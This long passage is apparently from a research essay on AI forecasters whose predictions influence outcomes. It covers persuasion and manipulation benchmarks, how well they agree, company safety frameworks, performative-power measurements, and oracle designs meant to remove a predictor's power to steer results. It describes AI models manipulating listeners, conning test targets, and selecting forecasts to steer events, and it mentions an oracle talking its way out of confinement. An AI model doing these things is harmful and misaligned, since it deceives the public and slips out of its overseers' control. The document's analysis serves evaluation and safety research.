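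Passing the tests does not make a predictor useful either. Perdomo considers an event whose probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average and passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce this to 0.01.

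Perdomo concludes that a good predictor of social events should use its influence to steer them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a predictor that does this as a danger. They disagree less about the mathematics than about who chooses the outcome. In Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same error, but one makes the event nearly impossible and the other makes it nearly certain. Lower error is a reason to choose either of them over a forecast in the middle, but somebody still has to decide whether the event should happen.

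### Experiments with trained models

The results above come from proofs, worked examples and small simulations, none of which tested how a trained AI system chooses among several self-consistent forecasts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a related loop in an experiment that trained four language models to predict their own behaviour, using records of that behaviour. The models learned to do this, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting, so after a single round a model's predictions could fit its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour. The paper calls this a fixed-point problem.

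This is evidence that a forecast and its target can move together in a real model. It is not a case of selection, because the experiment did not establish whether several self-consistent predictions existed or test whether different starting points led to different ones. The model also changed through its own training, not through people reading its forecasts.

A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Experimenters could give a language model a series of startups, let simulated investors react according to Heitzig's curve, and continue training the model on the results. Some copies would start with forecasts near 0.4 and others near 0.85. Half of each group would be trained with the outcome treated as fixed, and the other half by comparing the scores of different forecasts. If the theory holds for real models, copies trained the first way should end near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where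 they started, and copies trained the second way should move past those figures towards 0 or 1. The experimenters could also test the copies' persuasive skill before and after training to see whether it affected the startups' outcomes.

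## What persuasion tests measure and why they miss selection

That experiment would need a measure of persuasive skill. In most existing tests, researchers give a model a goal, such as getting a donation or changing an opinion, let it talk to a person or another language model, and record how much the listener's behavior or opinion changes. The persuasion proxy relies on these tests, since it assumes that a model that cannot influence such a listener cannot influence the readers of its forecasts either.

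### Four test designs

OpenAI designed two of the tests as games. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays a target with $100. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses a version in which the two exchange messages for up to ten rounds, and the game ends early if the target donates or withdraws. The score is the average donation over 250 games.

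In MakeMeSay, the persuader knows a secret codeword and tries to make another model, the listener, say it during an apparently ordinary conversation. After 15 rounds, the experimenters ask the listener to guess the codeword. The persuader wins if the listener said the word before the persuader did and then fails to identify it. The score is the persuader's win rate over 50 codewords.

A third design measures change in stated opinion. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, let a model argue for the claim, and ask again. A control group has a neutral conversation or none. If people who talked to the persuader end at 53 on average and the control group ends at 41, the persuasive effect is 12 points. In an automated version, a simulated listener rates its support from 1 to 5, and the score is the change divided by the largest possible change. If the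 listener moves from 2 to 3, the score is (3 − 2)/(5 − 2), or one third.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The test uses 600 claims, from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and a simulated listener who starts out disbelieving them. A separate model reads the persuader's latest message and judges whether it tries to change the listener's mind. Kowal and colleagues count attempts because an argument that fails with one listener may still work on another.

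Models differ widely on this test. In a 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fewer than 10 per cent of the plainly harmful claims, while Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all of them. Gemini's rate also fell from about 90 to about 25 per cent when it reasoned longer before answering, so a model's willingness to persuade can evidently change a lot while the underlying model stays the same.

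### How well the tests agree

If these tests all measured one skill, they would rank models in much the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published methods on the same fifteen models, using the same simulated listener and the same judge wherever a method needed one. They compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests order the models identically, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

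One of the nine tests gave unstable results. Among the other eight, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.25. Seven different models ranked first on at least one of the nine. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each of the eight gave consistent results when the researchers split its items in half and compared the halves.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also gave every model a knowledge test and an instruction-following test, and averaged the two scores to measure general capability. The table shows how closely scores on each of the eight persuasion tests track that average.

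| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | raise a simulated listener's support for a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | justify preferring one argument to another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | talk a simulated person into eating less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | make a text written by a person more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | make the listener say a codeword unawares | 0.58 |
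| Benign Request | talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | con the listener out of money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | convince the listener of a false answer | −0.57 |

Five of these tests mainly involve rational persuasion, meaning open argument, and their results agree fairly well, at 0.56 on average. The other three, MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and False Claim, call for manipulation, and their average agreement is 0.03. This division is tentative because there are only eight tests.

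Refusals explain part of the low agreement between tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, so it ranked near the bottom on manipulation, although it was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. Excluding refused and empty attempts raises the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

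This correction misses unstated refusals, so a model that persuades very well when it argues as instructed can still get a low score. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly because it corrected the falsehood in 64 per cent of the paragraphs that were supposed to defend it. In the paragraphs where it did argue as instructed, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model.

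The disagreement is worst among the most capable models, which matter most for safety decisions. The average correlation is 0.35 among the ten smaller models but 0.00 among the five frontier models. Google found similar inconsistency in nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A model's success at manipulating people in one domain, such as finance, did not predict its success in another, such as health (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

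### Scale, training and the number of claims

The largest study of how persuasion grows with model size is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and measured the change in stated opinion against a control group. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model raised its persuasive effect by 1.59 percentage points. In symbols, if C is the amount of computation,

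effect ≈ constant + 1.59 log₁₀ C.

A hundredfold increase in computation should therefore add about 3.2 points, or 1.6 for each tenfold increase. When the researchers gave open models identical conversational training, the gain per tenfold increase was similar, at 1.83 points. But among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of later training alone, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

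Some of that later training can target persuasion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one that a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older and much larger GPT-4o. Developers' choices therefore affect persuasion scores at least as much as size does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that telling models to rely on information helped some more than others.

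The conversations that changed opinions most were those with the most factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later set of experiments, shows how much the number of claims matters. AI changed opinions by 4.1 points more than elite debaters did, even though the researchers had used the same AI to help coach them. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12 and the AI's advantage vanished. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well.

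Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues could question again.

### Company and EU rules

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists a manipulation threshold under misuse, next to cyberattacks and weapons, and calls it exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can substantially and systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm is a likely result.

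OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three areas of dangerous capability. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and noted that similar frameworks at other companies also lacked the category. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

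Anthropic published its own opinion-change test in 2024. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood for a formal commitment. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk if they sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They warn that a single test could falsely reassure regulators, and advise asking which tasks a company used and how it scored refusals.

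Google's threshold would not clearly cover a forecaster that chose among accurate forecasts, because people might read the forecasts without interacting with the model, and no one would need to misuse it. OpenAI's restriction on campaigning would not apply to a forecast about a bank.

### Why selection escapes the tests

Persuasion tests measure how well a model pursues an aim that the experimenters have chosen, such as getting the target to hand over money in MakeMePay or arguing an assigned side in an opinion test. A newspaper's AI that could truthfully print a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a bank run must first choose a figure, and that choice largely determines what happens to the bank. Persuasion scores cannot reflect how a model makes such a choice, because the experimenters make it for the model.

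The Attempt to Persuade Eval comes a little closer to detecting selection, since it lets the model decline to persuade. But the evaluator looks for messages that appear intended to change someone's beliefs or actions. "The chance of a bank run is 90 per cent" looks like an ordinary answer to a question, and it reads the same whether the forecaster chose it by tossing a coin or because it had bet against the bank.

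The tests also measure listeners one at a time, because each person's answer must not depend on what the other participants heard. Otherwise, comparing people who heard an argument with people who did not wouldn't give a clean estimate of its effect. But depositors act on a forecast mainly because other depositors have heard it too.

A simple calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a forecast of a run, shown to depositors separately, would convince 2 per cent of them to leave. Suppose also that every expected departure gives m other depositors, on average, a reason to leave. The total is

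2 + 2m + 2m² + … = 2/(1 − m) per cent,

as long as m is below 1. That comes to 4 per cent if m is 0.5 and 20 per cent if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, departures multiply until hardly anyone is left. A persuasion test would record 2 per cent each time. It could do so quite accurately and still not distinguish a bank that loses a few customers from one that fails.

Persuasion tests also differ from forecast selection in what the listener is asked to believe. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what information to reveal about some fact and a rational receiver updates their beliefs accordingly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses criminal trials, in which the defendant is guilty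 or innocent before anyone speaks and the court's opinion cannot change that.

The base rate limits how often a sender can persuade a rational audience. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the court convicts whenever it thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. If the court knows how the prosecution chooses its evidence, the court's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30 per cent over many trials. The court can therefore reach an estimate of 50 per cent or more, and so convict, in at most 60 per cent of trials (0.3/0.5), however the prosecution selects its evidence.

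That limit does not apply to banks for which a forecast of a run and a forecast of calm would each come true if announced. A forecaster could cause a run at every one of these banks by always announcing one. Depositors who learned of this habit would have even more reason to withdraw, because they would expect other depositors to know about it too. In a trial, understanding the sender's strategy makes the audience harder to persuade, but here it can make the forecast more effective.

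One of the nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran is a three-way debate, in which the tested model defends a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and the other two participants can influence each other. But the right answer doesn't depend on how many of them change their minds, and neither gains anything by matching the other.

A predictor can therefore score zero on all of these tests and still determine which of two outcomes happens. The random process in the bank-run experiments could not hold a conversation, yet it determined round by round whether four of the six groups at the middle setting suffered a run. Claude Fable 5.1 can hold a conversation, but it scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused to trick someone into saying a codeword. That refusal does not indicate what probability it would give if a newspaper asked how likely a run was.

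### Trust earned by accuracy

A defender of the persuasion proxy could reply that the random process had no influence over anyone who ignored it. Depositors act on a forecast because they at least partly believe it, and a speaker's credibility has always been part of persuasion. On this view, a trusted forecaster is a persuasive one, and the tests only need to measure persuasion more broadly.

None of the large bank-run groups ended up following the forecasts, which everyone knew were random. A forecaster with neither a good record nor persuasive skill cannot count on selecting the outcome in a large population, especially when that outcome requires most people to stay calm.

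But a forecaster without persuasive skill can earn trust by being right. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026) treats as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Contests of this kind score the probabilities that entrants submit and give no credit for eloquent explanations.

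Strong results in forecasting contests give readers good reason to believe a forecaster's next figure. They give much less reason to believe that the forecaster will choose well when any of several figures would come true if published, because the contests mostly cover events that the entrants' forecasts barely affect. Readers may not notice this difference, and the forecaster's record will not show it.

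Current tests leave out most of this trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuaders and listeners in their 2026 experiments were strangers. Researchers could tell listeners about a model's forecasting record and measure how much more their views changed. This experiment would be useful, but its result would depend on the record and the audience as well as the model. For example, the same model would score differently after winning a forecasting contest, even if it had not become better at arguing.

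Readers may also act on a forecast without trusting the forecaster. Like the investor who sells after a doubtful downgrade, a depositor may withdraw only because others are likely to believe the figure. An opinion test would show no change in this depositor if it measured belief in the forecaster's reliability, but a large change if it measured expectations about other depositors. Existing tests cover political issues and debatable claims, so they do not measure beliefs about other people's behaviour.

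### Persuasion scores as a sign of general capability

Another defence of the tests is that they are informative even though they do not measure selection. To steer deliberately, a predictor has to work out how people would respond to forecasts it has never published. That takes considerable general ability, and so does doing well on most persuasion tests. The 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and their success at changing people's opinions. A model that persuades badly is therefore probably weak in general, and a weak model is unlikely to understand a market well enough to manipulate it.

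This is a reasonable inference for small models that make an honest attempt at the task. Subjective Opinion ranks models in almost the same order as general capability does, and most of the tests put the smallest models near the bottom. For a developer who already knows that a model is small and weak, a persuasion test adds little beyond some confirmation.

The inference fails when something other than a lack of ability lowers the score. Refusals lower it, and capable models refuse most often, which is why False Claim ranks models roughly in reverse order of capability. Specialised training could also lower it. A system trained from the start to output only probabilities might forecast very well but be unable to write a paragraph. Its persuasion score would be close to zero, yet it could be the system best able to predict how investors will react to each figure.

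Training can also make a model more persuasive without improving its understanding of the world. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to make a model with only 3 billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger ones. A high score may therefore come from a model with a poor understanding of markets. Overestimating a model in this way is less dangerous than underestimating it, since it would lead a developer to be too careful.

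Frontier models pose the hardest problem for this defence, because they are the most likely to understand response functions and the persuasion tests' rankings of them show no agreement on average. If two tests can't establish which of five frontier models is more persuasive, neither provides much evidence about which would be better at an ability that neither measures.

Some selection also requires no understanding, as when an oracle publishes whatever success rate its last forecast produced. General capability therefore matters for steering but much less for unintended influence, which is just as harmful to the startups that fail because of it.

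### What persuasion can do that selection cannot

Selection can only bring about outcomes that people would sustain once they expected them. In the bank experiment, when early withdrawal paid so little that nearly everyone waited, a forecast of a run had no effect. Persuasion isn't limited in this way, because it can change what people want or what they believe about the facts.

In a persuasion test by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. One person's donation did not depend on the others', so there was no set of self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. The AI still raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers. Merely forecasting generous donations would probably have raised much less.

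In the newspaper example, persuasion would move the whole response function, while selection picks one of the points where it meets the diagonal. Between 10 and 60 per cent, the curve is at most 5.4 percentage points below the diagonal. Suppose a model campaigned against the bank and raised the probability of a run by more than that, whatever the newspaper printed, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The curve would then lie above the diagonal everywhere below 100 per cent. The only self-consistent forecast would be a certain run, so the newspaper could no longer print a reassuring forecast and be right.

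Reassurance would take less persuasion. Between 60 and 90 per cent, the curve is at most 0.022 above the diagonal. A campaign that lowered the probability of a run by slightly more than this would eliminate both alarming forecasts and leave only one self-consistent forecast, at about 7 per cent. Modest persuasive skill can therefore remove a forecaster's choice of outcome, or let whoever runs the campaign determine the outcome.

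A model could also combine selection with persuasion by choosing the forecast it preferred and then supporting it with dozens of claims. The claims would help most where the forecast comes true only if a large majority acts on it. So persuasion tests are still worth running on predictors, and a high score is a good reason for caution, especially if the predictor can talk to its readers as well as publish numbers.

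### Acting on a low score

A low score is more informative when the developer reports refusals separately and uses several tasks that match the risk, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend. If a model used its full ability on all of them and persuaded hardly anyone, the developer could be fairly confident that it would not talk individual users out of their money or their political views in similar conversations. Some doubt would remain because the listeners in automated tests are language models, and people may respond differently.

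A low score on a persuasion test would justify publishing a model's rainfall forecasts, as far as influence is concerned, because nothing readers do will change the weather. It would partly justify giving a private forecast of a bank run to a single depositor, whose withdrawal would make little difference to a large bank. It would not justify showing that forecast to all the depositors at once, because each would then have to consider how the others might react to it, even though the model's arguments would be no better than before. To find out whether that matters, a developer has to compare what people do when they see different forecasts, which a test of arguing for an assigned claim does not measure.

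## Measuring influence directly

Researchers can compare what people do under different predictions without assessing whether any of them is persuasive. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure based on such comparisons for video sites, search engines and other companies whose algorithms affect many people. Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes or behaviour that a company could cause by publishing different predictions.

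### The formula

In symbols, performative power is

P = max over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

For a traffic service whose 1,000 users choose between a motorway and a back road, the sum runs over all N = 1,000 drivers, and u is any one of them. The value z(u) is 1 if driver u takes the motorway under the service's present predictions and 0 if they take the back road. F is the set of alternative predictions the service could publish, f is one of them, and z_f(u) is the same driver's choice if the service published f. The function dist measures the difference between z(u) and z_f(u), which here is 1 if the driver would switch roads and 0 otherwise. E averages over chance, such as whether the driver checks the app that morning.

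Suppose one alternative prediction would make 100 drivers switch and another would make 300 switch. The averages are 0.1 and 0.3, and P is 0.3, the larger of the two. P would still be 0.3 if half of the 300 moved onto the motorway and half moved off it, leaving the traffic on both roads unchanged.

Because P is a maximum, testing a single alternative gives a lower bound on it. The reasons for people's reactions do not enter the formula. A driver might switch because of trust in the service, habit, or the knowledge that other drivers will be looking at the same map. As Hardt and colleagues point out, power is not the same as harm. The 300 drivers might all get home sooner.

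Hardt and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, performative power limits how much accuracy a predictor can gain by changing people's behaviour instead of learning to predict it. This limit does little to stop a predictor from steering outcomes by choosing among self-consistent forecasts, because two such forecasts can be equally accurate.

### Reordering search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an early measurement of how much traffic a search engine can redirect by moving a link. It used a browser extension that ran in the background while volunteers searched as usual. The study came out of a legal dispute that depended partly on this question, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping-comparison service in search results.

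Each time someone searched on Google, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and displayed the results. It could leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It never added or rewrote anything. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

In the usual order, the first result had a click rate of 43 per cent. When the extension swapped it with the second result, the rate fell to 24 per cent. Swapping it with the third lowered the rate by 27 percentage points, more than half. On searches that normally bring up a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and also displaying advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66 per cent. The swaps changed no wording, so redirecting this traffic required no persuasive text.

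Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. If an engine had predicted which link would be most popular and put it at the top, its prediction would therefore have been right on average under every order tested. For this reason, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's usual order still had some merit, because its first choice drew more clicks in the top place than other results did there.

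The researchers recruited a convenience sample by approaching volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. The mechanism also differs from that of a bank run. People click on the top link because they trust the engine or have limited attention, and they gain nothing from clicking where others click, so the experiment is good evidence of influence without persuasive skill but not of coordination.

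Later experiments have used more people. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 US Reddit users screenshots of popular posts, ten at a time, in rotating order. Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth lowered the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40 per cent. It did not significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was, so measuring only changes in opinion would have missed nearly all of this influence. Only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices.

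Search pages have also changed since the 2024 study, and Google now often places an AI-written summary above the links. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) followed 1,065 people in January and February 2026 and used a browser extension to remove the summaries for some of them. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on ordinary links 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who had it removed. A later article by Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 per cent. The reduction occurred mainly when the summary was at the top of the page. The swaps had separated the effect of position from the effect of text, but this experiment mixes the two because a summary can answer the question by itself.

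### Counting only forecasts that come true

Performative power counts every prediction that a company could publish, including wrong ones. To measure selection, one could count only the self-consistent forecasts and take the difference between the highest and lowest outcomes that they produce. Nobody appears to have published such a measure, so the version here is only an illustration. Since a self-consistent forecast equals its outcome, the selection range is simply

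highest self-consistent forecast − lowest self-consistent forecast.

In the startup example, investors would make either forecast, 0.1 or 0.9, come true, so the range is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The range stays the same even if the predictor writes badly, provided that investors still read the number and trust it just as much.

| Case | Range of outcomes over all forecasts | Self-consistent forecasts | Selection range |
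|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 0.90 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Newspaper and bank | 0.87 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weak response, R(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rainfall | 0 | one | 0 |

In the first two cases, a forecaster who must stay accurate keeps most of the influence they would have if they could publish anything. In the third, the forecaster has some influence but cannot choose among accurate forecasts.

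But a small change in the audience can eliminate the selection range. Suppose a few investors never see the forecast and behave as if there were none, so that the startup's chance of success becomes 0.98R(p) + 0.02 × 0.4. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the original curve is less than half a percentage point above the diagonal, and this slight dilution pulls it below. The only remaining self-consistent forecast is about 0.11, and the selection range falls from 0.8 to zero. With a steeper response function, the range would persist under much more dilution. The range therefore depends on both the forecaster and its audience, and an estimate for one audience may be badly wrong for another.

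### What an estimate requires

Anyone who knew the response function could read the selection range off it, but for a real audience nobody does. An estimate has to start from the facts that shape it:

- the payoffs, since forecasts in the bank-run experiments had a large effect at only one of the three early payments;
- the size of the audience, and how far its members trust the forecaster and expect others to trust it;
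- the rival forecasts that the same people can see.

The effect of rivals is the hardest to predict. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecast would have a different effect from one of several competing forecasts. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, competition between just two firms with interchangeable services reduces each firm's performative power to zero, because people go to whichever firm offers them more. Forecasts in a coordination game may not be interchangeable, because a depositor wants to know which forecast the other depositors are following. This favours the best-known forecast even if a rival is just as accurate.

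### Publishing one of two forecasts at random

The most direct test would be to publish one of two self-consistent forecasts at random. An experimenter could recruit many separate groups of investors, each deciding whether to fund a small project with modest sums of real money. The experimenter would first show forecasts from across the scale to some pilot groups, and no forecast to others, to find out which forecasts come true. If those were 0.1 and 0.9, the experimenter would then toss a coin for each remaining group and show all its members one figure or the other, in identical wording.

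The success rate after forecasts of 0.9, minus the success rate after forecasts of 0.1, estimates the selection range only if each forecast proves accurate in its own group. Otherwise, the experiment would measure the influence of forecasts in general, whether or not they are self-consistent.

Ordinary records are a poor substitute for this experiment, since a startup with a forecast of 0.9 may have succeeded because it was a good startup rather than because of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers can separate the two causes if the predictor's past forecasts were suitably randomised, came in discrete steps or varied in a complex enough way. They aren't guaranteed to be able to do so if the forecasts were a smooth, fixed function of each case's features. Heitzig draws a related distinction between treating an oracle's answer as evidence about the world and treating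 it as an intervention. Choosing the forecast by coin toss makes it an intervention.

The coin flip has to choose one forecast for the whole group. In the search experiment, the extension could randomise each search separately because people do not see one another's clicks. But an investor's best choice depends on what the other investors have read, so showing 0.9 to one member and 0.1 to the rest would test something else. Each group therefore counts as a single observation, and the experiment needs many people. With 20 groups for each forecast and a true range of 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.19 either way. That would take 400 people in groups of ten, or 3,360 in groups of 84.

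The same experiment could test the persuasion proxy. Some groups would see only the figure, while others would also read an argument for it written by a model with a high or low persuasion score. If the range were about the same in every group, persuasive skill would have contributed little to the forecaster's influence.

Arifovic and Jiang's bank-run experiment comes close to this design. At the middle setting, the share of depositors who withdrew was 51 percentage points higher after run forecasts than after calm ones. But each group saw both forecasts many times, so habits could carry over from one round to the next. Everyone also knew the forecasts were random.

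Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran a related experiment in an online music market where 12,207 people listened to and downloaded songs by unknown bands. They inverted the displayed popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole. An experimenter who publishes forecasts for many startups should therefore check the whole set as well as each forecast.

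### Obstacles outside the laboratory

No one can observe what would have happened if an unpublished forecast had been published, so the experiment has to rely on average results from similar groups. This works well for tens of thousands of searches but badly for a national election or a banking crisis, which may have few comparable cases.

Researchers also cannot assume that results from small groups hold for larger ones. In the bank-run experiments, only small groups learned to follow the forecasts. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a worst case in which people in the sample make the predictions come true but the wider population makes them false. It also shows that the more predictions change people's behaviour, the harder it becomes to generalise from the resulting data. Estimates may therefore be least reliable where a forecaster has the most influence.

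Experimenting with real bank runs would be unethical, partly because depositors could not consent on behalf of the banks' employees and borrowers, who would also suffer. Even a harmless experiment might be dishonest. Both forecasts would be correct, but readers would probably assume that the forecaster had no choice between them. If the experimenter explained the coin toss, people might stop trusting the forecast, and the experiment would no longer measure the influence of a trusted forecaster.

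Outside researchers also have limited access to the systems they would want to test. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a trade-off between experiments run by a platform, which leave the platform in control, and independent ones, which can observe less and may conflict with the platform's policies or with ethical requirements. A browser extension only partly solves this problem for forecasts, because it changes what its own users see but not what everyone else sees.

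Where researchers cannot randomise, they can look for situations that resemble random assignment. Hardt and colleagues took an existing estimate of how position affects clicks on search advertisements and showed that it is a lower bound on performative power if one user's clicks do not affect another's. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21 per cent. Credit ratings might allow a similar comparison, because nearly identical firms can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off between two grades. Their later default rates would indicate how much the grade itself affected defaults and whether both grades proved accurate, but only for firms near the cut-off.

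## Designs that take the choice away from the predictor

A developer who cannot measure how far a predictor could steer an outcome may still be able to remove its choice among self-consistent forecasts. Researchers have proposed changing the question, the form of the answer, or the way developers score it.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Usually people do read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally a random event, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If o is the answer, F the quantity in question, S a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

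I × S(F, o).

The answer cannot affect F when nobody reads it, so the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have after an erasure. There is only one such value, so the oracle has no choice to make. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) likewise explains in causal terms that the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens after people read the answer, because this has no effect on the reward.

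Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because their answers assume that nobody will read them, and so may no longer apply once people do. In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 40 per cent if the oracle declines to answer, so a counterfactual oracle would publish 0.4. Once investors read that figure, the chance would fall to 31 per cent.

The same error appeared when Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore got a forecast of 6 and earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when people read them. The only self-consistent forecast for that company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5,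 so the design made the forecast less accurate without removing any choice from the predictor.

Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning is one people can prevent from coming true. A regulator who can rescue a bank would benefit from knowing it would otherwise fail. But a depositor needs to know what other depositors will do after reading the forecast, which a counterfactual forecast leaves out.

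The design also needs real erasures. To learn to predict whether a medical treatment works, an oracle needs somebody to test the treatment after an erasure. Nobody must then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly warns that safety depends on the exact counterfactual, on how the model represents it, and on interactions between oracles. If a forecaster is popular, a missing forecast might itself alarm people.

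None of this requires the oracle to be unpersuasive. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that could talk its way out of confinement, and they remove the reward for doing so. Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts persuasion directly by making the oracle pick from a short list of safe answers, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". This leaves the oracle little room to argue, but a "yes" to "Will there be a run on this bank?" could still start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

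### Reporting a range

Heitzig still asks the oracle what will happen after people read its answer, but has it publish a set C of probabilities instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the startup's chance of success if the oracle publishes C. For a single number p, f({p}) is the response function R(p). Publishing the empty set ∅ means declining to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline of 0.4.

One might require only that f(C) lie somewhere in C. But {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test and have no value in common, so there is no smallest answer and somebody has to choose again. The full range from 0 to 1 also passes, and tells the founder nothing. Heitzig therefore imposes a stronger condition:

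C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ is any subset of C, including C itself and the empty set. Investors who read a range may settle on some part of it and act on that. The condition requires that every such reading lead to a chance of success in C, and that every number in C result from some reading. The set {0.9} fails because the empty set is one of its subsets and leads to a chance of 0.4, which is not in {0.9}.

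Let F(C) be the right-hand side. Adding numbers to C can only add readings and therefore results, so if A ⊆ B then F(A) ⊆ F(B). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, there is then a smallest set C for which F(C) = C. To see why, call a set C closed under reading if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no reading of it leads outside it. The range from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let L be the set of numbers that all such sets share.

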